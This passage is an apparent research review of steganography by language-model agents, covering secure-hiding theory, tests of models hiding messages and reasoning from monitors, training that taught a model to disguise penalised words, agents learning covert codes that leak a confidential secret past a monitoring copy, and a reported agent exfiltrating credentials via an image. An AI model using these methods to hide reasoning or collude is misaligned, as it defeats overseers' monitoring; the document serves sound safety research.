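To hide a message perfectly, the sender must know the exact distribution of the output the monitor expects. A model's probabilities give that distribution only for the model's own output with a given prompt and sampling settings. If the monitor expects a comment from that model in that situation, the sender can match the distribution perfectly. But the theorem no longer guarantees that the message is hidden if the comment is supposed to come from a human colleague or a different model, because the sender has matched the wrong distribution. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that even good models approximate complex distributions poorly and that what counts as normal drifts over time.

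The sender does not always need to know the source's exact probabilities. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a perfectly secure scheme for any source in which each symbol depends only on a limited number of earlier ones. That limit is all the sender needs to know about the probabilities, and the rate of hidden data still approaches the entropy of the source. The paper also shows that some assumption about the source is unavoidable. Limited dependence is a doubtful assumption for prose, where a name on the first page can determine a word on the tenth.

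Hidden messages must also match ordinary output in everything the monitor can observe. In the model of Hopper and colleagues, every bit carries a time stamp, so a sender whose text is indistinguishable from ordinary output can still be detected if it posts at unusual times. The length and number of messages presumably matter in the same way.

The monitor faces a similar problem, because nobody has a reference distribution for the written reasoning of language models, as Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. Collecting benign examples would require already knowing which examples are benign. They propose judging a message by how much it helps those who can decode it, rather than by how it looks. A sloppy sender is still not perfectly secure when the reference is missing, because the statistical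 evidence remains, but the monitor may not be able to recognise it.

A model does not draw its own tokens, so using a scheme of this kind requires control over the software that samples them. Schroeder de Witt argues that tool-using agents may be able to implement such schemes. The theorems do not establish what models can hide without that control, so this has to be tested empirically. A perfect match to ordinary output also protects only the text, not the software that produced it. A University of Oxford statement on the coupling result warned that somebody might find the steganography app on a user's phone, and an operator who can inspect the programs an agent runs could find its steganography software in a similar way.

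A hidden message needs enough entropy in the text that carries it, and text from current models is often quite predictable. In *Semantic Steganography*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran three established token-level methods on ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese-English model, and got between 0.17 and 0.18 hidden bits per token. At that rate a 200-token comment holds about 35 bits, compared with 300 bits at 1.5 bits per token, and a 256-bit key would take eight comments. A compressed, weaker version of the same model gave 0.26 to 0.27 bits per token. Bai and colleagues conclude that more powerful models have lower entropy, which is plausible, but two versions of one small model are weak evidence for it. Entropy also depends on sampling settings. If the software always takes the most probable token, the entropy is zero, and a sender whose text must match ordinary output exactly can hide nothing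 in the choice of tokens.

A sender who ignores low entropy, where the next word is nearly certain, can produce text that satisfies a human reader but fails a statistical test. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2025) present a scheme that aims for plausibility and does not claim formal security. They compared its output with 1,000 real Reddit posts, scoring each text's probability with a language model. The disguised texts fell within the range of the real posts but were, on average, less probable than the texts hidden inside them. The same shift appeared when a different model did the scoring. Norelli and Bronstein attribute it to places where only one continuation is sensible. For example, nearly every writer would follow "Gaius Julius" with "Caesar" in a sentence about the Gallic wars, but their scheme often has to use another word.

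So low entropy reduces the rate at which messages can be hidden, and senders who don't slow down are easier to detect. Hiding is still possible, though. The speech model in the coupling experiment had only 0.35 bits per sample, but it produced 24,000 samples a second. An agent that writes thousands of words a day may have plenty of capacity for hidden messages even at 0.17 bits per token.

The perfectly secure schemes assume that sender and receiver agreed on a secret beforehand, out of the warden's sight. Two copies of a model that have never been in contact may have no such secret. Public-key encryption doesn't need one, because the receiver publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages that only the receiver can decrypt. *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, by Backes and Cachin, applies this idea to hidden messages and defines security even against a warden who interferes.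 Schroeder de Witt, citing work by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) among others, goes further and holds that the parties need no shared secret key at all if the channel has enough entropy. His claim covers only monitors that watch without interfering and have limited computing power, and it requires strong assumptions about what the two parties have in common. They must still follow the same scheme and look for each other's messages in the same place, which is probably harder to arrange than doing without a shared key.

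**Exact decoding.** The sender chooses tokens but transmits text, which the receiver has to split into tokens again. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a sender who produces "no" and "body" as two tokens. The receiver sees "nobody", which is also a single token in the model's vocabulary, and cannot tell whether the sender used one token or two. One wrong split can disrupt decoding for the rest of the message. Of 29,979 transmissions that *TI-StegoAlign* (2026) analyses, 265 had a mismatch, and 120 of these had errors in more than 35% of the remaining hidden positions.

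This failure has been known for years and can be fixed. In *Addressing Segmentation Ambiguity in Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2022), which ran 10,000 trials in each language, the receiver split the text wrongly in 1.2% of English trials, 3.9% of Russian and 6.3% of Japanese. A corrected method had no errors and reduced capacity by only 4% in English and 8% in Japanese. In *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2026), 88 of 1,800 uncorrected messages failed to decode, while six corrected schemes decoded every completed message. In 48 of the 88 failures, the receiver got wrong bits with no sign of an error, so it would not have known to ask for a repeat.

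In the efficient schemes, the receiver also needs the same model and preceding text as the sender, because it recomputes the sender's probabilities. An outsider who sees only a posted comment may not have the private instructions and files that the agent was working from. Small numerical differences between machines can also cause decoding errors. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) also objects that the coupling method has some bit errors of its own and is too slow for a model's full vocabulary. The errors seem minor, since Schroeder de Witt and colleagues measured fewer than one in a million bits at the setting they used. The objection about speed is stronger, because their GPT-2 tests limited the choice to the more likely tokens. These obstacles don't invalidate the premise, though, because Hopper and colleagues gave a construction in which the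 receiver needs the key and the text but no access to the source, although its rate is much lower.

### A monitor that changes the message

Even when all four premises hold, the scheme can still fail, because perfect security in Cachin's sense assumes that the warden reads messages without altering them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list this assumption among their main limitations and call it unrealistic in some settings. Token-level schemes are fragile when the text is altered. When Bai and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped parts of the text, one standard scheme on ChatGLM2-6B had a decoding score below 8%. After paraphrasing, the score was zero. A warden can destroy a hidden message this way without suspecting one, but altering the text does not reveal whether there was one.

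Whether a hidden message can survive tampering depends on how much the warden may change. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive a warden with a fixed limit, such as altering at most 1% of the bits, although they describe their most general construction as impractical. They also recognized that a warden without limits can always destroy the hidden message by replacing each message with a new one drawn from the same distribution. The replacement looks just as ordinary but has no connection to the secret. An operator could do nearly the same to an agent's comment by having another program write a new one from the same facts. The sender could then hide information only in what the new comment has to preserve, such as which facts it reports.

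## How well language models hide messages and reasoning

A language model that doesn't control the software that samples its tokens can hide information only through what it chooses to write, and the skill this takes depends on the model's role. A sender must hide a message in text that still serves its ordinary purpose and gets past the monitor. A receiver must find the message and decode it correctly. A model that hides its own reasoning must solve one problem while writing about something else, and then use the hidden steps.

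A good score in one role is a poor predictor of scores in the others. Most studies also tell the model to hide something, so they measure its ability to do so, not whether it would without being told.

### Short messages in ordinary text

In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (first circulated in July 2025, ICLR 2026), Zolkowski and colleagues tested how well language models can hide messages and reasoning. Under ordinary conditions, the models could not encode even a short message without a monitor noticing. They could when given extra help, such as a scratchpad the monitor did not read and the chance to agree on an encoding scheme.

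A model writes one token at a time and cannot go back to fix a word that spoils the code, so a private scratchpad helps by letting it draft and check a message before sending it. An agreed scheme gives the receiver the code needed to read the message. An operator can prevent private drafting by letting the monitor see the agent's working notes. Preventing an agreed scheme is harder, since two agents may have been in contact before or may independently think of the same code.

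A result from the same year looks better for the sender. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025) reports that commercial models, when told to, hid messages that went undetected in most cases, with up to 65% accuracy for 24-bit messages, the equivalent of three characters of plain text. But Karpov, who led that work, explains in *NEST* (2026) that it required sender and receiver to coordinate beforehand, so the two findings are compatible.

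### Testing sender and receiver separately

When a hidden message fails to arrive, a pass-or-fail score doesn't show whether the sender or the receiver failed. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored the two roles separately. They gave a model an everyday request, a short private message and an encoding rule, and told it to hide the message in its answer. The same model then tried to recover the message from the answer, given the request and the rule. A program that was given the message also searched the answer for it, using a fixed list of methods.

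Three smaller commercial models each wrote 400 answers under each of six rules, producing 7,200 texts in total. In a further comparison, all three tried to read the same 158 texts.

| Model | Program found the message | Same model recovered the message | Messages read from 158 shared texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.0% | 89.2% | 157 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.8% | 52.9% | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.5% | 58.8% | 1 |

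The receivers missed 168 messages that the program could find, so receiver errors caused at least 7% of the 2,379 failed transmissions. The receivers also recovered 946 messages that the program could not find and that did not appear openly in the text, and these cases remain unexplained.

Some messages failed because the sending model wrote too few sentences. One rule hid the message in the first letters of every other sentence, which requires a long answer. GPT-5.4-mini got all the letters right in only 17 of 400 texts, and 337 of its answers were too short to hold the message. Under an easier rule that used every sentence, it placed 78% of the letters correctly, but only 210 of the 400 texts had every letter right.

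Most of the rules specified how to turn a message into a code but not where in the text to put the code. The researchers noticed that the models sometimes put it in the lengths of words or in their first letters without being told to. After they added six such patterns to the program, it found messages in 706 texts, 675 of them by Gemini. The patterns produced no matches when the researchers paired 1,500 texts with unrelated messages, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The change moved Gemini from last of the three models as a sender, at 42.8%, to first. A monitor that checks only for known patterns could misjudge a model in the same way.

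Gemini wrote 153 of the 158 shared texts, with the message encoded in the word lengths, so the comparison in the last column favours Gemini. Still, the other two models had the same texts and encoding rule and could decode almost nothing. A monitor built on one model may therefore miss messages that a copy of the sender decodes easily.

Tailor and colleagues tested what was stopping the weaker readers by giving them 72 of Gemini's texts and an explanation of how to extract the code. Claude then decoded 57 messages, up from 5, and GPT-5.4-mini decoded 30, up from 16. When the researchers extracted the symbols for them, GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed all 72 messages and Claude 56. Extracting the symbols from the prose was evidently the hard part. One likely reason is that a model receives text as tokens rather than letter by letter, which makes it hard to count the letters in a word.

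A correct answer from the receiver doesn't prove that it decoded every character. The researchers edited texts so that the hidden message changed by one character. In 44 of 58 cases, Gemini still returned the original message, and it returned the altered one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini followed the change in 48 of 49 cases. In one example, it ignored an edit that turned "media" into the non-word "meeia", but it followed another that turned "care" into "case". Gemini may be correcting what it reads towards something sensible. That would help with phrases, which can still be understood with a few wrong letters, but hurt with passwords, which must be exact.

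These results all involve senders and receivers who know the rule. Some of the messages were poorly hidden because the text contained a visible string of computer code characters, which any attentive monitor would question.

### Messages in pictures

In October 2026, Bryan Chan and three colleagues on a Singapore AI safety fellowship published a test of how well current models can pass hidden messages in images. According to Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026), a press account of the study, they told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages, written in 15 languages, in pictures and let it choose the method. A separate session of Fable, given the pictures but not the code that drew them, recovered 39 of the messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 of them. Fable recovered 42 of 50 messages that Astra had hidden. With so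 few pictures, the differences between these scores may be due to chance.

In 33 of its 50 pictures, Fable used the heights of objects such as buildings or stars to stand for letters. One picture of a night sky encoded a 34-letter sentence. A code of that length can carry about 160 bits (log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per letter), compared with 24 bits in the earlier text experiment. The heights usually survived a screenshot, but the colour codes mostly did not, according to Clubic's *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*.

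The Austrian newspaper Heute notes that neither model invented a new kind of code. Astra favoured Morse code, but also used braille patterns and the first letters of names. This probably helps explain how the models could read each other's pictures without agreeing on a code, since both chose well-documented ones. The receivers were also far stronger models than the ones Tailor and colleagues tested, and the session that decoded Fable's pictures could write a program to measure every object.

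A message that needs no key is poorly protected. In Simmons's prison, Alice and Bob share a secret that lets Bob read messages Willy can't. Fable's second session had no such secret, so a monitor running the same model with the same instructions should recover about as many messages. The pictures hid their messages only from someone who wasn't looking for them. Clubic reports that the receiver knew a picture might contain a message, although its instructions also told it to presume nothing. Outside the experiment, one internet user had to ask very leading questions before Fable and Astra found the sentence in the stars.

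A monitor can't treat the 78% as a detection rate, because that also requires knowing how often the receiver would report a message in a picture that has none. Chan and colleagues had trouble spotting the hidden sentences themselves. They do not see an immediate danger, because the decoding is obvious to anyone who watches the model's tool calls (the commands it sends to other software).

Clubic reports that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent moved data by converting a server's reply into an image, which it then decoded to obtain credentials for online storage. The agent was both sender and receiver, and the account does not suggest that the image had to look ordinary to anyone.

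### Reasoning in cipher

To hide its reasoning, a model has to think in the hidden form, not just translate a finished message into it. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, tested the easiest version of this, in which the text need not look innocent. For each of 28 ciphers, they prompted and fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) up to ten models to reason in the cipher. They measured how well the models could still reason by their accuracy on mathematics problems.

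A model's accuracy could fall sharply when it reasoned in a cipher, even if it could translate the cipher into English. The most capable models struggled with lesser-known ciphers but could reason accurately in familiar ones such as rot13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Models tended to perform better with ciphers that appeared more often in their training text. Accuracy improved only slowly with more fine-tuning data.

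Any monitor would treat a page of ciphertext as suspicious, and the familiar ciphers, which models handle best, are also the easiest to decode. Steganographic reasoning should be even harder for models than reasoning in cipher, because the visible text also has to make sense. But models might work better with ordinary words than with scrambled letters, so this needs a separate test.

### Reasoning behind a cover text

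Karpov ran such a test in NEST ("Nascent Encoded Steganographic Thoughts"). The version published at ICML covers 34 models, up from 28 in an earlier version. In each trial, a model had to answer an ordinary question in sensible prose while using the same prose to work on a hidden task. Karpov instructed it to encode the hidden content in the first letters of sentences. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the question and the answer but got no hint about the method.

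Karpov switched off the models' separate internal reasoning wherever he could, and left out current Gemini models because he couldn't be sure it was off. The models therefore lacked the private scratchpad that had helped in the experiments of Zolkowski and colleagues. These tests show what a model can hide when it can reason only in the text it sends.

He first checked whether models could put a given message into the text. Nearly all could do it with the first letters of sentences, but none could reliably use double spaces or invisible characters. A simple program handles invisible characters without error, so a channel's theoretical capacity can far exceed what a model can use unaided.

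The next task, counting, tested this embedding skill on its own. The model received a sequence of evenly spaced numbers and had to encode their digits, so it had almost nothing to work out. With four digits in total, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, encoding 92% of the numbers correctly. That score gives partial credit, and only 54% of its sequences were entirely correct. Its partial-credit score fell to 79% at eight digits, 46% at ten and 12% at fifty.

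Opus 4.5 encoded sequences of eight single-digit numbers without a mistake. The numbers in each sequence were different and evenly spaced, so only a handful of sequences were possible, such as counting from 1 to 8. The result shows that the model can follow a letter rule through eight sentences of sensible prose, but not that it could encode an arbitrary message, such as a password, in the same way.

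The monitor missed at least 88% of the encoded texts in every group for the three leading models that Karpov examined. It caught about one in a hundred of Opus 4.5's single-digit texts. A monitor that isn't told what to look for apparently detects nothing unusual in the first letters of sentences, although a program written for the scheme could extract them instantly.

The reasoning tests had very different results. Karpov gave five models arithmetic, equations and mazes. He adjusted the difficulty for each model and kept the problems it could solve with visible step-by-step reasoning but not by answering at once, so that hidden reasoning could make a difference. For comparison, he also had each model print 400 full stops before its answer. Full stops carry no information, but each extra token lets the model do another round of internal computation. If hidden steps in the text help, they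 should help more than the full stops do.

A hidden attempt counted as a full success if the answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it printed dots. The success rate was at most 11% for every combination of model and task, and zero for most. The table compares the two methods problem by problem. For the hidden attempts, it counts only correct answers in which the monitor detected no open reasoning.

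| Model | Solved only with hidden reasoning | Solved only with dots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

Karpov concludes that every model did better with the dots than with hidden steps. For GPT-5.4-mini, the result of 11 against 14 looks more like a tie, but even a tie would mean that the hidden steps added nothing. In the failed attempts, some models reasoned openly despite the instruction, some refused, some encoded something but got the answer wrong, and some produced text that only looked encoded. When a model solved the hidden problem, the monitor usually caught it.

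Karpov wondered whether remembering the instructions' rule for turning digits into letters had used up the models' attention, so he repeated two of the task types without it. He regards the outcome as the same. But for Claude Opus 4.6, the number of problems solved only with the dots fell from 128 to 5. Dropping a task type can explain at most part of that decrease. Either the dots helped much less the second time or the hidden attempts did much better, and the totals alone don't show which.

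Opus 4.6 solved at least 128 problems by printing full stops, all from a set Karpov chose because the model failed them when it answered immediately. It did the extra work in its internal state, where a monitor has no text to read. A model that is bad at steganographic reasoning may still do some reasoning that a monitor can't read, at least on problems of this size.

### What training can produce

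The models described so far all had instructions to hide something. In *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision*, McCarthy, Skaf and colleagues (2025) gave no such instruction, and the pressure to hide information came from training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a higher reward. The reward was the model's task score minus a penalty for using certain words in its reasoning, which a simple program searched for. The model would normally need these words to solve the problem.

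This imitates what a well-meaning developer might do. Suppose a model reasons openly about cheating on a test, and the developer penalises it for writing such thoughts down. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up cheating, or by continuing to cheat and expressing the thought differently. If cheating still earns a reward, the second option scores higher.

In successful runs on two toy tasks, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, learned to replace the forbidden words with other symbols and carried on reasoning as before. To test whether the model's reasoning depended on the symbols, McCarthy and colleagues forced a fixed symbol into it on one task. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, where guessing would give 50%, but stayed at 98% when they inserted neutral text instead. In another task, the penalties applied to a set of names, and the model also learned to disguise names that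 had never appeared in its training.

Karpov objects that this is not steganography, because the substitutes were in plain view and anybody could have asked the model what they stood for. He calls it ciphered reasoning, since the model makes no attempt to conceal that it is hiding something. McCarthy and colleagues define hiding relative to a particular monitor, and grant that a stronger monitor might detect it. Karpov is right on the definitions used here, because a human reader would notice the odd symbols. The result still matters because the model learned to get past the check it faced and had no reason to do more, which partly explains why its disguise was so clumsy.

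It is unclear whether a better check would have produced a subtler code or none. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an accompanying post, reports that the result was hard to obtain. Training can only strengthen a behaviour that the model happens to try, and often the model never tried a useful code. In other runs it found loopholes in the monitor instead. Karpov reviews other attempts that also had trouble producing hidden reasoning. Fabien Roger tried and failed to make a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reason in cipher by penalising reasoning that was easy to read. When Anthropic trained models against a monitor, it mostly got misleading justifications, which contain no hidden steps.

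### How far the results carry

Prompted tests may well understate what training could produce. They cover only the scheme the researcher prescribes, while training can find whichever scheme suits the model best. Gemini used word lengths without being asked to, which suggests that the scheme that suits a model best may differ from the one a researcher would choose. Karpov acknowledges that he tested no trained models and did not search for schemes that models might devise themselves. But the training results don't suggest that prompted tests understate the ability by much. Guo and colleagues found slow progress with more data, and in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, open models trained to hide messages achieved at most 60% accuracy for messages of only 4 bits. A much larger training effort on a stronger model might still succeed, particularly if two agents could learn a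 code through repeated interaction.

A refusal can also make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-4.1 beat the newer GPT-5 models on Karpov's counting task, partly because the newer ones refused more often. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused the instruction and then partly followed it anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 returned nothing in the first screening, so it never took the reasoning test. Its absence is evidence about its willingness under that prompt, not its ability.

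Toy tasks may instead overstate what a model could do in real work. An opinion question about coffee has thousands of acceptable answers, and the writer can begin a sentence with almost any letter. A bug report has to describe the bug, which leaves less freedom in wording. The messages were also short, and in the text experiments the receiver knew exactly when and how to look for them. An agent leaking data from a live project would have to hide the data and get it to a receiver while also doing its assigned work adequately.

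Real agents can run programs, which Karpov's models could not. A model that can't place invisible characters by hand could write a short program to do it, much as Fable's second session wrote one to measure the stars. This makes messages much easier to embed and read, but it doesn't make it easier to agree on a secret code. It also leaves a record in the tool calls. Whether toy tests underestimate or overestimate an agent's ability to hide messages may therefore depend mostly on whether a monitor sees the programs it runs.

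Some of these findings are more outdated than others. Zolkowski and colleagues reported failures in models from mid-2025 or earlier, which, according to Karpov, did not use extended reasoning. Those failures are a poor guide to what current models can do. On Karpov's counting task, the average score rose from 0.43 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.45 for Opus 4.1 and 0.55 for Opus 4.5. Three models are too few to extrapolate from, but the scores show no sign of levelling off. Of the message tests, only the image experiment used current-generation models, and they did well as both senders and receivers.

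The most recent findings on hidden reasoning come from OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), which reports no sign that the model conceals reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. OpenAI also says that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, based mostly on tests in which the model was told to evade them. It takes the lack of observed steganography to suggest that this risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits Karpov's results, in which a model could do some work without a readable trace but could not use a cover text to do more. The risk would extend to harder tasks if later models could solve them without writing out any reasoning, even if they never learned to hide reasoning in other text.

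## How agents come to share a code or a place to communicate

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers gave the sender and the receiver the same rule. Deployed agents usually have nobody to give them a shared rule, and without one the receiver sees an ordinary message even if the sender has hidden something in it.

According to *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), two agents must agree on a set of secrets that the channel can express, a way to turn each secret into visible choices, and a way to turn those choices back into the secret. If their common knowledge already contains exactly one such arrangement, they can start communicating immediately. Common knowledge is demanding, because each agent must know the rule, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end. In practice, a good chance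 that the other agent is using the same rule may be enough.

Agents can get a shared code by agreeing on one beforehand, by each picking the code they expect the other to pick, by learning one from the results of working together, or by acquiring one through training.

The simplest way for agents to share a code is to agree on it beforehand, and this works for any code, however arbitrary. It takes one earlier contact that the monitor missed or misunderstood, or a person who gives both agents the same instructions. A perfectly secure scheme requires more agreement, because the agents need a shared secret key and, as Motwani and colleagues note, the same sampling settings. A monitor that starts reading after the agreement will find no trace of it in the messages.

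### Codes that both agents would guess

People can often coordinate without talking, because one option stands out and each person expects the other to notice it too. The economist Thomas Schelling made such options, now called focal points, central to his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two agents could choose the same code this way without discussing it.

*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Fresh copies of the model, some acting as senders and others as receivers, each matched four values with four sentences, with no contact between them. When the sentences described the weather, both groups always ordered them from calm to stormy. When the sentences were four ways of reporting that an inspection had ended, with no natural order, a receiver would still have picked the sender's value 65% of the time,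 compared with 25% for random guessing.

The researchers then had a sender follow a fixed code while a new receiver tried to read it. With the favoured weather order, the receiver identified every value before getting any feedback on its guesses. With a scrambled order, it got every value wrong at first because the familiar order misled it, but it had corrected the mistake after eight rounds of feedback. Agreement in the separate questions did not always predict how well receivers would start. Agreement was perfect for sentences about compass directions, yet receivers started at only 59%, and for the inspection sentences they started at chance.

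Shared expectations can also support much larger codes. Two copies of Sol had to match 64 values with 64 meaningless letter tags, and the receiver was right 91% of the time before any feedback. Each tag, as one choice among 64, can carry 6 bits. Alphabetical order is an obvious way to sort such tags, though they also differed in other ways. In a test with 64 sentences describing weather, time and place, the receiver barely learned a code that conflicted with the natural order. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 3% over 24 rounds, though it saw only 24 of the 64 sentences in that time.

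None of these tests involved secrecy. The agents' instructions were to find a common code, and both agents could see the whole list of sentences. A real sender would also have to find a list that the receiver would recognise as the list of options.

If two agents would both guess the same code, a monitor running the same model could guess it too, just as it could understand the pictures that Fable and Astra made for each other. A code is harder for the monitor to guess if the agents developed it from experiences that the monitor did not share.

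### Learning a code from results

Dineen and colleagues tested whether two agents can build a code this way without being given a rule or a chance to negotiate one. In their simplest game, the sender sees one of four secret values, which the researchers have told it to keep confidential, and picks one of four summaries of the same public report. The receiver sees the summary and guesses the value. Both agents then learn whether the guess was right, which gives them one bit of feedback per round. The receiver never sees the correct value, even after a wrong guess. The model's parameters do not change, so any learning has to come from each agent's record of earlier rounds.

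A receiver can learn the code at one bit a round because the code is small. There are 4! = 24 ways to pair four values with four summaries, so it takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits to single one out. A right-or-wrong result supplies at most one bit, so a receiver needs at least 4.6 results on average to be certain of the code. Dineen and colleagues calculated that a receiver would reach 71% accuracy after four rounds and 97% after eight if the sender never changed its code and the receiver always guessed the answer that most of the remaining possible codes supported.

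The researchers ran 15 games of 24 rounds for each of nine pairs of models. Two copies of Sol ended at 95% accuracy, and six of the nine pairs did better than chance. Success depended on which model was the sender and which was the receiver. Sol learned to read the choices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but when the two swapped roles, accuracy stayed at 25% because Sonnet made the same guess in every final check. The experiments of Tailor and colleagues also showed that a good sender needs a capable receiver.

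Further games between copies of Sol tested the effects of memory and feedback separately. With both agents' records intact, final accuracy was 95%. Clearing the sender's record throughout the game reduced it to 39%, and clearing the receiver's reduced it to 25%, which is chance. The researchers also took games that had run for eight rounds, when accuracy was 54%, and continued each one both with and without feedback. Accuracy rose to 88% with feedback but only to 58% without it, so exchanging more messages did little on its own.

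### A test of confidentiality

In the main experiment, the agents had a more realistic job. One agent, the sender, worked for a security company and wrote short updates about an incident, based on a public report. The other, the receiver, worked for a customer and had to choose which of four network connections to block. The malicious connection was chosen at random each round, and only the sender knew which one it was. The sender was told to keep its identity confidential and to include only what the report supported, but the team scored a point whenever the receiver blocked the malicious connection.

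A third copy of Sol acted as the monitor. It saw the report and one proposed update at a time, with no record of earlier rounds, and was instructed to block unsupported claims and any apparent disclosure, including coded messages. The sender could see which connection the receiver had blocked and whether that choice was right.

This task is much harder than choosing among four summaries, because the sender can write an enormous number of updates. A receiver that learned the meaning of each exact wording would almost never see the same one twice, so it would do no better than guessing. The pair can succeed only if the sender settles into recognisable habits or the receiver generalises from one wording to similar ones.

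Five models each played ten 60-round games as sender, always with Sol as the receiver. The table shows accuracy in the final checks, with blocked updates counted as failures.

| Sender | Final accuracy | Accuracy without the receiver's history | Updates delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 80% |
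| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 10% |

With Sol as sender, the receiver answered 158 of 160 final checks correctly. A receiver with no record of the game did no better than guessing when given the same updates. The researchers also swapped in updates that the sender had written for a different connection, and in all 160 tests the receiver blocked the connection that the substitute indicated. The wording therefore carried the secret, and the receiver needed its experience of the game to decode it. By the end, the eight most recent rounds were enough for 95.6% accuracy.

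The weaker results have different causes. Luna's updates mostly got past the monitor but gave the receiver no information. The monitor blocked nearly all of Sonnet's updates, which explains why its score was far below chance. In the test without history, the receiver could still guess after a blocked update. A blocked update might have been a clumsy attempt at signalling or simply have contained a detail missing from the report, so Sonnet's score is weak evidence of whether it tried to leak. Opus conveyed the finding in three of its ten games. In one of them it used the first letters of adjectives, and the receiver identified 13 of 16 findings even without its history, so the code was closer to a focal point than to something the pair had learned.

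Sol was a lenient monitor. The researchers later judged the 320 final updates from Sol and Terra and found that 92 either made claims beyond the report or spelled out the answer in the initials of the opening words. Sol had approved all 92. A stricter monitor would have blocked some of them but would not have closed the channel, because in the other 228 updates the receiver identified the finding 220 times with its history and 63 times without it.

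Only four updates spelled out the answer, and those look deliberate. For the rest, it is unclear whether the sender meant to disobey. It could see which wordings had led to a point and may have come to favour them without planning to disclose the secret. The leak is a problem for an operator who needs to keep the secret, whether or not the sender intended it.

### Could a monitor learn the code too?

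The monitor in these games had less information than the receiver, but it could have been given more. For 30 of the simpler games, with Sonnet sending and Sol receiving, Dineen and colleagues built a decoder using only the receiver's past successes. For each summary, the decoder returned the guess that feedback had most often confirmed. It decoded 61% of the final messages, close to the receiver's 65%.

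An operator who records the messages, the receiver's actions and the results has everything such a decoder needs. Decoding would be harder when agents write freely, because there would be no fixed list of summaries to count. Still, a code that two agents have learned from their shared history is secret only from someone who lacks that history. This makes it less secure than the key Simmons's prisoners share, which Willy never sees.

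The same experiments suggest that a message the receiver fails to read can still be decoded later. The researchers worked out each game's code from the messages and true values in the final checks, then applied it to messages from round four. This decoded them about 10 percentage points more accurately than the receiver had at the time. A receiver that keeps old messages might therefore be able to decode them once it has learned the code. Dineen and colleagues leave open whether agents would manage this from their own records.

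### What rewriting the updates did

A defender can also reword the messages. Dineen and colleagues had a separate copy of Sol paraphrase each approved update, using only that update and the public report. When it paraphrased the final updates of the ten finished Sol games, the receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%.

The drop is larger than it looks, because errors are so costly. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the three other connections, the capacity of each update is

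C = 2 − H(e) − e log₂ 3,

where e is the share of wrong answers and H(e) is the entropy of a right-or-wrong outcome with those odds. At 98.8% accuracy this gives about 1.9 bits per update, and at 45% about 0.14. A pair that used the code to send a 256-bit key would need roughly 140 updates in the first case and 1,900 in the second.

The paraphraser was much less effective when it rewrote every update from the first round. In three new games played this way, all three pairs were behind matched pairs whose updates arrived unchanged after 20 rounds. By round 60 they had reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, against 100% for the matched pairs. By the same formula, the residual capacity was between 0.8 and 1.3 bits per update. Neither agent knew about the rewriting. The sender remembered its own words and the receiver remembered the rewritten ones, but the feedback still let them find differences that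 survived paraphrasing.

It is unclear what those differences were. The paraphraser often changed the facts as well as the wording, for example by adding a claim. If it did so consistently, the agents may have been using differences in content. Only 10 of the 48 final checks in these games had an original and a rewrite that both stayed within the report and stated the same facts. The receiver got nine of those 10 right with its history and two without it. That suggests some of the signal survived a faithful rewrite, but 10 checks from two games are too few to show how much.

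### How far the result carries

These games show that two monitored models can form a covert channel, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen. The secret was only two bits, and the receiver knew the four possible answers in advance. The agents also summarised the same report 60 times, which gave an honest writer little reason to vary the summary, so any variation stood out. In ordinary work the reports would change from day to day, and the receiver would have to separate differences due to the secret from differences due to the facts.

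Most importantly, the team was rewarded for doing exactly what the instructions forbade. This can happen outside a laboratory. Dineen and colleagues imagine one agent with classified information about enemy positions and another that plans evacuation routes but lacks clearance. Both want the evacuation to succeed. But many pairs of agents share no such goal, and many receivers don't find out soon afterwards whether they acted correctly. Without that feedback, the pairs in the simpler games stopped improving.

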